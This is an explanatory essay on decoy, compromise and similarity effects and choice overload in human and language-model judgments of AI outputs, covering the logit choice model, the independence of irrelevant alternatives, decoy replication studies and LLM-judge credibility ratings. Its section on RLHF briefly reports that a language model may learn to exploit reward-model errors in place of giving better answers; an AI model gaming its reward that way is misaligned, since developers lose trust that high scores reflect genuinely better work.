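# Context effects and choice overload when people judge AI-generated options

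## How people are asked to choose between AI outputs, and what the methods assume

Context effects are changes in how people choose between options, or rate them relative to each other, caused by the other options shown alongside them. A shopper torn between a cheap camera and a good one may lean towards the good one once the shop adds a third that costs more than the good one and takes slightly worse pictures. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied these effects for half a century. In *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions*, Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2018) credit the three best-known effects as follows: the similarity effect to Tversky (1972), the attraction effect to Huber and Puto (1983) and the compromise effect to Simonson (1989). Choice overload is the related idea that people may choose worse, or not at all, because they have too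 many options.

Both ideas bear on AI systems because developers collect human choices between AI outputs and use them to train and compare models. If the choice depends partly on what stood next to the winning output, so does whatever the developer learns from it. (Machine-learning papers often use "context" for the prompt, or for a circumstance such as the film genre in which someone prefers one actor to another. In research on context effects the word means the other options.)

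### Raters and users

Companies and research groups pay or ask people, called raters, to judge AI outputs for training or evaluation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, in which the rater chats with a model and then marks a preference between two possible answers. The eight-point scale runs from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other and has no midpoint, so the rater cannot declare a tie. Other interfaces, such as the public comparison site Arena, allow ties. A rater may also score a single response from 1 to 5 or rank a group of responses.

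Much of this detail is discarded before training. Anthropic reduced its eight-point scale to a record of which answer the rater preferred. Developers who start from scores can do something similar. For the UltraFeedback dataset, they paired the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) found that early projects had collected group rankings, scores together with rankings, or choices between two responses, and that developers often reduced all of these to pairs of one chosen and one rejected response.

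Users, by contrast, choose because they want something. ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers and asked which they prefer. Midjourney, an image generator, returns several pictures for each request, and according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the companies behind such generators train their models further on which pictures people select. People also pick from recommendation lists and from phrase suggestions in text editors, though these picks may never be used for training. Unlike raters, who usually have to answer, users can ignore all the suggestions if they like none of them.

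In all these formats, "chosen" means better than the alternatives shown. A rater still picks a response even when all of them are wrong. The textbook also lists the number of options among the things that may alter results. It describes designing these interfaces as closer to an art than a science, since few people have studied how small changes to them affect the answers. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to the textbook, no open model as of 2026 had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

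### From choices to a changed system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard procedure for turning such choices into a different model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that happens to share the textbook's title, set out the usual sequence:

1. The developer takes a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on good example answers.
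2. Raters compare pairs of the model's responses to the same prompt.
3. The developer trains a reward model on these comparisons. This is typically another language model whose output layer the developer has replaced with one that produces a single number, the score. Training adjusts it so that chosen responses score above rejected ones.
4. The developer adjusts the original language model so that its responses earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

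Raters play no part after the third step. The reward model scores responses that no rater saw, and the language model learns from those scores, so a distortion in the raters' comparisons can spread well beyond the prompts where it arose. Liu and colleagues also warn that the language model may learn to exploit the reward model's errors instead of giving better answers.

Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the chosen and rejected responses. It still relies on the assumptions described below because, as Liu and colleagues show, its formula comes from the same account of how scores produce choices.

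### The logit choice model

That account is the logit choice model. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, write it for an option set of any size. If S is the set and r(x) the score of response x, the probability that a person picks x is

P(x | S) = exp(r(x)) / Σ exp(r(y)), with the sum running over every y in S.

For two responses the formula bears the name Bradley–Terry, and it simplifies to

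P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If response A scores one point higher than response B, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. With a two-point lead, the figure is about 88 per cent. These shares depend only on the lead, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, and comparisons cannot show whether two responses are both good or both bad. The version for rankings, called Plackett–Luce, treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best from the full set, then the best from what remains, and so on. Economists have long used these formulas to model purchases and journeys, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the RLHF preference model is their binary logit.

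The independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the assumption that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities does not depend on what else is in the set. The logit model implies it in two lines:

P(A | S) / P(B | S) = [exp(r(A)) / Σ exp(r(y))] ÷ [exp(r(B)) / Σ exp(r(y))]

= exp(r(A) − r(B)).

The sum over the option set cancels, so no information about the other options remains. The same problem can arise without the exponential. As Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019) observe in *Learning Choice Functions*, any method that scores each option by itself and then picks the highest will make choices that do not depend on context, because the score does not take the other options into account.

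Regularity is the weaker assumption that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing any other option. Formally, P(x | S with z added) ≤ P(x | S) for any new option z. IIA implies regularity because, if the new option takes a share p and the ratios among the old options stay fixed, each old option's probability is multiplied by 1 − p. Regularity does not imply IIA, since the new option could take its whole share from one old option and leave the others' probabilities unchanged.

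If A's share rises when a third response is added, which violates regularity, and the rise is not due to chance, then the third response has changed how some people judge A and B. If everyone had a fixed ranking of all possible responses and picked the highest one available, a new response could draw people to itself but could not move anyone from B to A. A violation of IIA alone need not mean that anyone's judgment changed, because a mixture of people with different but stable tastes can also produce one.

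### Two responses and three additions

Suppose an assistant gives two responses to a question, and each is scored out of ten for accuracy and brevity. Response A scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for brevity, while Response B scores 5 for accuracy and 8 for brevity, so neither is better on both. Suppose also that raters who see only these two responses split evenly between them.

A new response, D, with (7, 3), is worse than A on both attributes but more accurate than B. This makes D a decoy, meaning an option that is worse than one rival on every attribute but not worse than the other rival on every attribute. The attraction effect is a rise in the share of people who choose the option that dominates the decoy, here A, when the decoy is added. Few people should pick D itself, but A clearly beats it and B does not. A rise in A's share violates regularity, and therefore IIA, which is why the effect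 has drawn so much attention from choice theorists, though researchers dispute when it replicates.

Now response E, with (10, 1), replaces D. E is extremely accurate and very long, and no other response dominates it. A was the long and accurate extreme of the pair, but it now lies between E and B. The compromise effect is a rise in an option's share when an added extreme option makes it the middle one. A's share should therefore rise, as it should with D, and the rise would again break regularity. Pfannschmidt and colleagues define both effects more loosely, as a gain relative to the rival. By their definition, the result would still count if A fell from 50 to 45 per cent while B fell to 35. That result would break IIA but not regularity.

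The final case adds a reworded copy of A, with the same scores of (8, 4). People who prefer accuracy now split between two equally good responses, while those who prefer brevity still have one. In the similarity effect, adding a near-copy of an option reduces that option's share more than it reduces the share of a dissimilar rival. Neither A's share nor B's rises, so regularity holds, but the ratio of A's share to B's falls from 1:1 to 1:2, which violates IIA. Xu and colleagues make the same point with guesses at a stranger's favourite pet. If "dog", "cat" and "feline" have equal scores, the logit model gives each a third, so adding a synonym for "cat" cuts the share of "dog" from a half to a third.

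The percentages in this table are invented and serve only to show the direction of each effect.

| Added response | Logit prediction | Pattern under the effect | Assumption broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A 50, B 50 | | |
| Decoy D (7, 3) | A 48, B 48, D 4 | Attraction: A 56, B 40, D 4 | Regularity and IIA |
| Extreme E (10, 1) | A 40, B 40, E 20 | Compromise: A 52, B 28, E 20 | Regularity and IIA |
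| Copy of A (8, 4) | A 33, B 33, copy 33 | Similarity: A 25, B 50, copy 25 | IIA only |

All three additions are closer to A than to B, yet the first two are expected to help A and the copy to hurt it, so the predictions can conflict. Shoppers can read price and size on a label, but raters have to judge accuracy from the response itself, and they may not notice that D is worse than A on both counts. A rater who doesn't notice has no special reason to favour A and may treat D as one more long, accurate response. D will then take votes from A, as a copy would.

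Showing raters only two responses at a time keeps the third one off the screen. Xu and colleagues got a reward model that favoured the less popular kind of response with four responses in a set, but they accept that the flaw is not pronounced when a reward model learns from pairs in the usual way. The assumption can still cause errors with pairs, because each response must have the same score in every pair it enters. Suppose raters split evenly between A and B, and 95 per cent prefer A to D because A is plainly better. A and B then have equal scores, so the model must predict that 5 per cent will choose D over B. But D is two points more accurate than B, and raters who put accuracy first might well choose it. If 40 per cent did, no set of scores would fit all three comparisons. Raters also judge many pairs in a row, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that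 their preferences may shift along the way, while the training treats every judgment as independent.

### The voting condition of the same name

Voting theory has its own "independence of irrelevant alternatives", and the two are easy to confuse. The voting version is a condition in Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules that combine many people's rankings into one group ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem*, it requires the group's comparison of two alternatives to depend only on how individuals rank those two. It restricts the rule for combining rankings and makes no claim about how likely a person is to choose any option.

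In RLHF, a reward model combines the preferences of many raters. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, treat the training procedure as a voting rule in which raters are the voters, responses are the candidates and the learned scores are the result. They build on a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) that the standard procedure ranks responses by their average win rate against all the others in the dataset. This is close to the Borda count, which gives a candidate a point for each rival a voter ranks below it.

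The running example shows how the voting condition can fail even when every rater is consistent. Suppose three of five raters care only about accuracy and prefer A to B, while the other two care only about brevity and prefer B to A. On that pair alone, A comes first. Response C, with (4, 7), is then added to the dataset, and the raters compare every pair equally often. The accuracy raters rank the responses A, B, C, and the brevity raters rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C with 60 per cent of the raters, an average of 60. B beats A with only 40 per cent but beats C with all of them, an average of 70, so the learned scores now place B above A.

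No rater has changed their mind about A and B, so there has been no context effect. The fitted model is a logit model, so it still satisfies IIA for choice probabilities. The voting condition has failed, because the group's ordering of A and B depended on how people felt about C. Since C is also a decoy for B, someone who looked only at the learned scores could easily mistake this for an attraction effect. Telling the two apart requires checking whether the raters choose differently between A and B when C is shown.

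### Choice overload

Choice overload occurs when having more options makes the outcome of choosing worse. People may put off or abandon the choice more often, be less satisfied with what they pick, or pick something worse than they would have from a shorter list. Overload concerns how well or how easily people choose at all, whereas a context effect concerns the relative standing of two options.

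Context effects and choice overload can each occur without the other. If an assistant offers twenty responses instead of two, many users may give up from overload, while those who persist still choose A and B in equal numbers. Adding D to the pair may move votes from B to A without making the task noticeably harder. Context effects also depend heavily on whether the third response in the example above is D, E or a copy, whereas overload is a claim about how many options there are.

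Overload also leaves different traces in data from users and from raters. The usual logit formula cannot represent a user who closes the window, because its probabilities add up to one over the responses shown. A developer can add "none of these" as a scored option, but regularity then requires that its share never grow as the list gets longer, whereas overload through deferral would make it grow. Raters, who usually cannot decline, may answer carelessly instead. Liu and colleagues describe reward models that multiply each score difference by a measure of the rater's reliability, so that an unreliable rater's choices are treated as closer to random. Many such models use a fixed value for each rater, so they would not fit a careful rater who has been worn out by a long list.

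## The decoy experiments and the dispute over when they replicate

In 1977 the psychologist Duncan Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) then reported violations of it when business students chose among products such as beers and cars. Other researchers have since found the same effect dozens of times, but nearly always with options described entirely in numbers. Attempts with pictures, tastes and verbal descriptions have mostly failed. The reasons for those failures matter here because AI outputs seldom come with numbers attached.

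### Six products and four decoys

Huber and colleagues asked 153 students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera films and television sets. The students knew only two things about each option, such as its price and a quality rating. Each set had two contenders, neither of which beat the other on both attributes, and a decoy, which only one contender dominated. Researchers call that contender the target and the other the competitor. Each contender was the target for some of the students. Huber and colleagues also varied the decoy's values on the two attributes.

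| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality rating | Target's average gain, all products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 | |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 | |
| Decoy of lower quality | $1.80 | 40 | 13 points |
| Decoy of much lower quality | $1.80 | 30 | 13 points |
| Decoy with a higher price | $2.20 | 50 | 4 points |
| Decoy with both faults | $2.20 | 40 | 8 points |

Only the decoy in the bottom row is worse than the target on both attributes, as response D was worse than A. The others match the target on one attribute and are worse on the other, and researchers count them as decoys too.

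Across all the products and positions, adding a decoy raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points. The share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, violating regularity. Students chose the decoy only about 2 per cent of the time. The average gain ranged from 16 points for television sets to 2 for lotteries, but only 33 to 40 students saw each decoy, so the figures for individual products are rough.

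The effect looked much weaker when Huber and colleagues compared the same students' choices with and without decoys. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. They had chosen the target 56 per cent of the time with a decoy present, and chose it 53 per cent of the time without one. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students had repeated their earlier answers, which would hide part of the effect.

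### Compromises and choices that others will judge

In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) proposed that people who cannot decide between two options pick the one they could best defend. In his main experiment, 372 marketing students chose products from small sets. He promised some students confidentiality and told the rest that their classmates would evaluate their choices and might ask them for reasons.

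One of the choices was between a $1.90 beer and a $2.80 beer with a better quality rating. Students chose the cheaper beer 31 per cent of the time when they saw only these two, 43 per cent when a decoy favoured it, and 19 per cent when a decoy favoured the other beer. Across the beers and a similar pair of cars, the gap between an option's share when the decoy favoured it and its share when the decoy favoured the other option was 17 percentage points wider among students who expected to justify their choices.

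This pressure helped the $2.80 beer more than the $1.90 beer. When the $2.80 beer was the target, 87 per cent of the students who expected an evaluation chose it, against 67 per cent of the others. When the $1.90 beer was the target, 44 per cent and 42 per cent chose it. Simonson inferred that many students expected their classmates to think better of them for choosing the higher-quality beer.

To test the compromise effect, Simonson used five calculators, ranging from one with few functions and a low risk of repair to one with many functions and a higher risk. Each student chose from three adjacent models in that range. Students chose the calculator with 16 functions 48 per cent of the time when it was the middle option and 26 per cent when it was at one end. Across five types of product, an option's share of choices was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle,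 and nine of the 11 increases were statistically significant.

The calculator figures compare one set of three with another, so they cannot show whether regularity failed. A test with calculator batteries is cleaner because the third battery was unavailable and so could not take choices from the other two. Students read about that battery, then chose between one that lasted 12 hours and one that lasted 14. When the unavailable battery put the 12-hour one in the middle, 66 per cent chose the 12-hour battery, compared with 40 per cent when it was not in the middle.

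Having to justify a choice increased the compromise effect by only 2.6 points on average, which was not significant, although a pilot study with 147 students had found a clear difference. Simonson also asked 100 psychology students to predict how a class would react to each choice. The students expected dominating and middle options to draw less criticism, but thought only the dominating ones were easier to justify. Some described people who habitually choose the middle option as "wishy washy".

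### Three explanations

Simonson's explanation is that dominance gives people a reason for their choice. A rater torn between accuracy and brevity has no conclusive argument for response A (8, 4) or response B (5, 8). Once D (7, 3) appears, the rater can at least point out that A beats D on both attributes, whatever weight anyone gives them. Simonson recorded people thinking aloud as they chose, and one of them had said that distance mattered far more than variety in a supermarket. This person first chose the nearest shop, then noticed that another was both closer and better stocked than the third, and switched to it. The middle option offers a different reason, that it is a safe choice for someone unsure which attribute matters more. Neither reason requires numbers, so if Simonson is right, decoys should work with drinks, photographs or essays as long as people can see that the decoy is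 worse than the target. They should also work better on people who must defend their choice.

Another explanation is that the decoy stretches the range of an attribute. With only A and B, brevity runs from 4 to 8, and B's four-point lead covers the whole range. D extends the range down to 3, so the same lead now covers four-fifths of it and may seem less impressive. A's lead in accuracy still covers the whole accuracy range. The 1982 results only partly fit this explanation. The decoys that stretched the range without also raising the price worked best, but a decoy that stretched it twice as far worked no better. Huber and colleagues concluded that range alone could not explain their findings.

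Stretching also needs something like a scale. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, point out that a watered-down grape drink does not obviously make the difference between cherry and grape seem smaller. Simonson and Tversky's (1992) related idea, that people compare the rates at which one attribute is exchanged for another, has the same problem. If one step up in a range of cars costs $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon and the next costs $7,000, the middle car looks like a bargain, but nobody can work out those rates without numbers for both attributes. Both ideas therefore predict a weaker effect, or none, for options that people taste or look at.

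People may also compare options two at a time, one attribute at a time, and keep a rough count of wins, as Huber and colleagues suggested. With only A and B, each wins once. Adding D gives A two more wins, because A beats D on both attributes, but gives B only one more, because B beats D on brevity and loses on accuracy. The totals are then three wins for A, two for B and one for D. This requires no numbers either, only a sense of which option is better on each attribute. If people judge each response as a whole, however, D may lose to both A and B, which gives neither an advantage. Counting wins cannot explain the compromise effect by itself, because all three responses win twice when the extreme response E (10, 1) replaces D.

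### What happened when the numbers went away

Frederick and colleagues ran 38 studies to see how far the attraction effect extends. In 19 of them, people chose among options such as fruit, jelly beans, films, or apartments shown with a photograph of the view. Typical decoys were a mouldy orange and an apartment with a dirty window. None of the 19 produced an attraction effect. In one, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, a powdered soft drink. Adding a half-strength grape version cut the share who chose ordinary grape from 53 to 39 per cent, though this fell just short of statistical significance.

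Drinks and fruit differ from the original products in many ways besides the missing numbers, so Frederick and colleagues also ran studies that changed only the format of the information. People chose between a gamble with a 73 per cent chance of a small prize and one with a 28 per cent chance of a larger prize, with or without a decoy for the riskier one. Some read the chance of winning as a percentage, and others saw it as the shaded part of a wheel. A similar study described the picture quality of televisions with either a rating or a sample photograph.

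| Choice | Target's share without and with decoy, numbers | Target's share without and with decoy, pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles for $197 or $516 | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
| Gambles for $12 or $33 | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
| Televisions at $503 or $350 | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

All three increases in the numbers column are significant, but none of the changes in the pictures column are. The gamble results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a ready reason is enough to move people towards the target. Almost nobody chose the decoy in either format, so people who saw the wheels apparently recognised it as a bad gamble, yet they still did not move. More people also took the risky gamble when they saw its odds as a wheel, even without a decoy. Once a decoy was added, the two formats gave nearly the same result, so part of the difference in the decoy's effect comes from how people chose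 between the two original gambles.

Frederick and colleagues then repeated the television study online with 4,033 people. At first, the decoy did not raise the target's share with either numbers or photographs. After a correction for people who seemed to be answering at random, an attraction effect appeared with numbers but not with photographs.

Putting numbers back had mixed results. The decoy raised the target's share from 34 to 41 per cent when people rated each television's picture quality before choosing, but did not raise it when people estimated the odds on each wheel first. Frederick and colleagues also repeated an older experiment that had combined numerical ratings with verbal descriptions. They found the attraction effect when they used both, but not when they used the descriptions alone.

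Across the project, significant attraction effects appeared in four of five comparisons with purely numerical options and in two of five where a picture or description accompanied the numbers. None appeared in the 27 studies where people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute directly.

Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reported a similar record in the same year. In 91 attempts across 23 product classes, they found 11 reliable effects. Some failures are expected with small samples, but significantly fewer attempts succeeded than the studies' statistical power implied. When they compared their scenarios, they found that verbal descriptions and pictures substantially reduced the effect.

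### The reply from Huber, Payne and Puto

Huber, Payne and Puto answered these criticisms in 2014 by setting out when the effect should not be expected. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava summarise their list in *The Attraction Effect in Perceptual Decision-Making*. The effect may shrink or vanish if people already strongly prefer one of the two main options, have trouble seeing that the target dominates the decoy, differ in how they weight the attributes, or strongly like or dislike the decoy.

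Some of the failed studies probably did break these conditions. A group may split evenly between cherry and grape because half of them love cherry and the other half love grape, and few of these people would change their minds because of a weak grape drink. A mouldy orange or an "earwax" jelly bean may cause disgust that has little to do with dominance. The gambles are harder to explain this way, because the odds and prizes were the same in both formats and a slightly smaller prize can hardly have disgusted people.

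Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2021) tried to settle the dispute by testing decoys with films while meeting every condition on the list. According to Rath and colleagues, they found no effect and concluded that the effect may be limited to stylised experimental materials. This result is the strongest evidence against expecting decoys to matter in everyday choices, because the 2014 reply cannot explain it.

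Even so, the attraction effect can occur without printed numbers. *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) reports three online experiments in which the options were points on a scatterplot. Two of them, about gyms and bets, gave good evidence of the effect, and the third was inconclusive. Viewers can compare points on a scatterplot one attribute at a time, because each point has an exact position on each axis. But the effect disappeared when odds were shown as shaded wheels, which people can also compare by eye. According to *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023), it is unclear why the effect arises only in some domains.

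### Rectangles, stars and the repulsion effect

Psychologists have also tried decoys in tasks with a correct answer, such as picking the largest of three shapes, with inconsistent results. Spektor and colleagues (2018, 2022) even found reversed effects when they arranged the shapes in a triangle.

Rath and colleagues argue that many of these studies used options that didn't qualify as decoys. Suppose the target is a rectangle 10 units wide and 5 high, the competitor is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. If width and height are compared separately, the decoy qualifies, because it never beats the target but is wider than the competitor. But the task is to judge area, and the areas are 50, 50 and 40. Anyone who judges by area will find the decoy smaller than both rivals, so it gives the target no special advantage.

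Rath and colleagues propose checking a decoy by having people choose between two options at a time. People should nearly always choose the target over the decoy, but split about evenly between the competitor and the decoy. Rath and colleagues designed star-like shapes that came closer to this pattern than rectangles did and produced an attraction effect even in a triangular layout. Rectangles in a triangular layout produced no effect overall, whereas earlier work had found a reversal. Rath and colleagues conclude that the effect is robust whenever the decoy is clearly worse than the target and not clearly worse than the competitor. However, their evidence comes from simple shapes, and their argument does not obviously explain why showing odds on a wheel would cancel an effect that appears when the same odds are shown as a percentage.

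When a decoy reduces the share of the option it most resembles, Frederick and colleagues call the reversal a repulsion effect. One possible cause is that a bad option makes similar options less appealing, as a poor French meal might put someone off good French food. Rath and colleagues describe another possible cause, from a model by Trueblood and colleagues (2022), which is that people pay more attention to comparisons between dissimilar options.

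Frederick and colleagues suggest that repulsion may be more common than attraction when options are described without numbers. The evidence for this is thin. The target's share fell in 14 of their 19 studies with realistic products, but some fall is normal, because a decoy that wins a few votes takes many of them from the similar target. The target lost more than the decoy gained in only about a third of the studies, and only one fall was significant once Frederick and colleagues allowed for this expected loss. In that study, adding a brand called Duck Fart reduced a bottled spring water's share from 70 to 52 per cent.

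### What carries over to AI outputs

The attraction effect mostly failed to appear when people chose from photographs or from verbal descriptions alone, which are the closest matches among these experiments to judging essays and images without printed scores. A developer therefore has no good reason to assume that one bad response in a set will shift raters by nine points, as the average decoy did in 1982. But these experiments do not show that the shift is zero, because none of them asked people to compare whole essays or answers. Experiments in which people judged the credibility of texts come closer to that task.

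The pairwise check from Rath and colleagues also suggests why decoys may be rare among AI outputs. A rater who judges overall quality will probably consider a bad response worse than everything else in the set. The response may be more accurate than B on some checklist, but if raters would pick B over it nine times in ten, it works like the small rectangle and favours neither A nor B. A true decoy would have to look plainly worse than A and about as good as B. This is harder to notice when responses have more attributes, and Huber and colleagues expected dominance to matter less as options became more complicated.

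Some AI outputs, however, come with numbers. A menu of AI models may list each model's price and benchmark score, a coding tool may show how fast each suggestion runs and how many tests it passes, and raters may see rubric marks next to each response. These displays are much closer to the beers in the 1982 experiment, particularly when people have no strong preference between the two best options. If the gain of nine percentage points carried over to two evenly matched responses, the split would become roughly 59 to 41. A logit choice model fitted to those choices would put the target ln(59/41), or about 0.36 on the logit scale, ahead of a response that raters had considered equally good.

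How raters work could also matter. Scoring each response on a rubric before choosing resembles the television study in which people rated the pictures first. A small attraction effect returned there, but not with the gambles. Raters who must justify their choice in writing, or who know that a supervisor will check their work, are in much the same position as Simonson's students who expected to be evaluated. They may lean towards the response that is easiest to defend and, like the students who chose the better beer, towards the one they think the supervisor wants.

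The failed replications concern the attraction effect, so they don't show whether people still favour compromises when options aren't described with numbers. Raters can easily see that one response is longer than another, and they could easily treat a medium-length response as the safe choice. With images, a compromise option has to lie between the others in style or content. A preference for pictures at the centre of a grid could look similar, but it might have more to do with where people look first.

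## Decoys in judgments of text by people and by language models

Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, tested whether decoys also affect judgments of longer texts. They had people read web articles about COVID-19 treatments and rate their credibility, then gave the same articles to nine language models. Adding a decoy made no overall difference to people's ratings but often changed the models' ratings, though not always in the expected direction.

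### A misleading article beside a worse one

Liu and He recruited native English speakers without medical training through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They analysed data from 540 of the 617 people who finished. Each person looked into one of three questions that experts had already settled: whether monoclonal antibodies can cure COVID-19, whether two common kinds of blood-pressure drug (ACE inhibitors and ARBs) can make it worse, or whether the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine can treat it. Participants worked through four pages of search results, opened at least three articles on each page and rated each one after reading it. The median participant took about 12 minutes, or roughly a minute per article.

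Liu and He controlled the top three results on each page. One article was correct, and another, the target, contained misinformation. In the decoy groups, the third article covered the same narrow subject as the target but was more obviously false. The control groups saw an ordinary article in its place. To sharpen the contrast, Liu and He edited the summaries in the list of results, adding details to the target's summary such as the university behind a study or the number of people in it. Some groups saw the decoy above the target and others saw it below. Each person saw decoys on all four pages or on none, so the study compares different people with and without decoys.

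The concern behind this design is that a crude falsehood might make a subtler one seem more credible. Similarly, a plausible error in one response could seem more credible to a rater who sees it next to a response with an absurd error on the same point.

### How a decoy can change a rating

When people choose, the shares must add up to 100 per cent, so a decoy that raises one response's share must lower another's. Ratings don't have this constraint, so a decoy could raise the target's rating without changing the correct article's, or raise both equally and leave their relative standing unchanged. It could also lower the target's rating by making readers suspicious of everything on that subject. Regularity and IIA are assumptions about choice probabilities, so neither applies directly to ratings. The equivalent assumption for ratings is that an article's rating does not depend on what else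 is on the page.

A higher rating doesn't necessarily mean that the reader believes the article more, but the developer sees only the rating. Someone who would have given the target a 3 out of 5 may give it a 4 after giving the decoy a 2, to keep the two well apart.

Whether the change matters depends on how the developer uses the ratings. Suppose response A would normally score 3.6 and response B 3.8. If the developer turns these scores into a preference pair, B is the chosen response. A decoy that raises only A's score by 0.4 makes A the chosen response instead, but one that raises both scores by 0.4 leaves the order unchanged. A reversal is more likely when the developer compares scores from different option sets, because A may have been rated beside a poor response and B beside a good one.

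### What readers and models did

Liu and He had the models rate the articles on a five-point scale in two ways. In one, a model rated all four pages in a single conversation and could see its earlier ratings, as people could remember theirs. In the other, it rated each page in a new conversation. The table gives the target's average rating without and with the decoy, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

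| Topic | People | GPT-4o, one conversation | GPT-4o, new conversations | GPT-3.5, one conversation | GPT-3.5, new conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-pressure drugs | 3.95 → 3.98 | 3.02 → 3.51* | 3.06 → 3.14 | 3.54 → 3.63 | 4.19 → 3.77* |
| Hydroxychloroquine | 3.68 → 3.62 | 2.88 → 3.27* | 3.29 → 3.44 | 3.75 → 4.01* | 4.50 → 3.81* |
| Monoclonal antibodies | 3.96 → 4.01 | 3.29 → 3.62* | 3.26 → 3.54* | 4.50 → 4.74* | 5.00 → 4.51* |

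People's ratings barely moved, perhaps partly because they did not think the decoy was much worse than the target. They gave it about 3.4 on every topic, which is probably higher than they would rate an obvious falsehood. One of Huber, Payne and Puto's conditions for the attraction effect is that people can see that the target is better than the decoy, and many of these readers apparently could not.

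Liu and He then looked at people who opened the decoy before the target. For blood-pressure drugs, these people gave the target an average rating of 4.44, compared with 3.95 in the control group. For the other topics, the difference was not significant. Blood-pressure drugs were also the only topic on which these people rated the decoy clearly low, at 2.81. This fits the idea that a decoy works only when people recognise it as bad. But people chose what to open, so those who read the decoy first may have differed from the rest. The control average in this comparison is also identical to that of the whole control group, which suggests that Liu and He selected people by what they opened in the decoy group but not in the control group.

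The results for hydroxychloroquine depended on whether people thought they knew the answer beforehand. The decoy raised the target's rating from 3.43 to 3.97 among those who had answered yes or no to a question about the topic before the study, but lowered it from 3.97 to 3.40 among those who had answered "not sure". Liu and He say the second group showed no decoy effect, but the fall was significant and larger than any of the significant rises. Readers with no opinion may have taken the absurd article as a warning about similar claims. Across all the smaller groups, three of 12 comparisons showed a significant rise and one showed a significant fall, so it would be hard to predict which raters a decoy would affect, or in which direction.

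### Whether a language model is a safer judge

Developers often replace human raters with a language model, called an LLM judge, because it is cheap and does not get tired. Liu and He's results suggest that neighbouring articles can still affect its ratings. When the models judged all four pages in one conversation, the target's rating rose significantly in 12 of 21 comparisons, fell significantly in three and did not change significantly in six. These counts omit Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, because their published averages duplicate those of a Llama model and some contradict the accompanying test statistics. GPT-4o's ratings rose on all three topics, by an average of 0.4 points.

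A rise of that size can change which article ranks higher. On the hydroxychloroquine pages without a decoy, GPT-4o scored the misleading article 2.88 and the ordinary article 3.06. With the decoy, the misleading article scored 3.27. A developer who pooled scores from both kinds of page could end up training a model to prefer the misinformation.

The pattern was much weaker when the models judged each set in a new conversation. The target's rating then rose in five of the 21 comparisons and fell in six. GPT-3.5 reversed direction and lowered its rating of the target on every topic. Liu and He conclude that keeping earlier judgments in the conversation amplifies the effect, so a developer has reason to start a new conversation for each set. The ratings will still depend partly on the set, since about half of them shifted even in new conversations.

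The comparison between people and models is not quite even, because the models had to read all three articles while people could skip the decoy. But even among people who opened all three, only one topic showed a significant rise. Liu and He ran each prompt 45 times, which gives a precise average for those articles but little evidence of how a model would treat others. With only four pages per topic, one odd article could account for much of a result.

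It is also unclear whether the models showed an attraction effect. In the control condition, GPT-4o rated the ordinary article on blood-pressure drugs 3.55, well above the target. It rated the decoy that replaced this article 2.74, so the target may have looked better simply because it appeared beside something worse. If credibility is the only thing being judged, the decoy is worse than both the target and the correct article, like the small rectangle in the experiments on area. The correct article may therefore have gained just as much as the target, but Liu and He tested only whether the target's rating changed.

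### Earlier tests with numbers

Most other researchers have tested language models with options described by numbers, the format in which decoys work best on people. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, examined whether training on instructions and human feedback gives models human biases. They had models choose among phones, frying pans, cars and properties, each with a listed price and quality rating, and put the options in every possible order. The table shows how many percentage points the target's share rose or fell when they added a decoy.

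| Model | Further training | Decoy favours the expensive product | Decoy favours the cheaper product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | None | −15 | −17 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instructions | −13 | −8 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instructions and human feedback | −2 | +8 |
| T5 | None | +2 | −15 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | −18 | +20 |
| Mistral | None | +3 | −5 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Instructions | +24 | −3 |

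Itzhak and colleagues conclude that further training strengthens biases. Their evidence is good for two of the three biases they tested, a preference for guaranteed prizes and a tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions, but much weaker for the third, the decoy effect. A general attraction effect would make both numbers in a row positive, and this did not happen for any model. With a third product present, Flan-T5 chose the cheaper product more often when it was the target and the expensive one less often when it was the target, which looks more like a preference for cheap products than an effect of dominance. Some of the decreases may also have come from models choosing the decoy itself.

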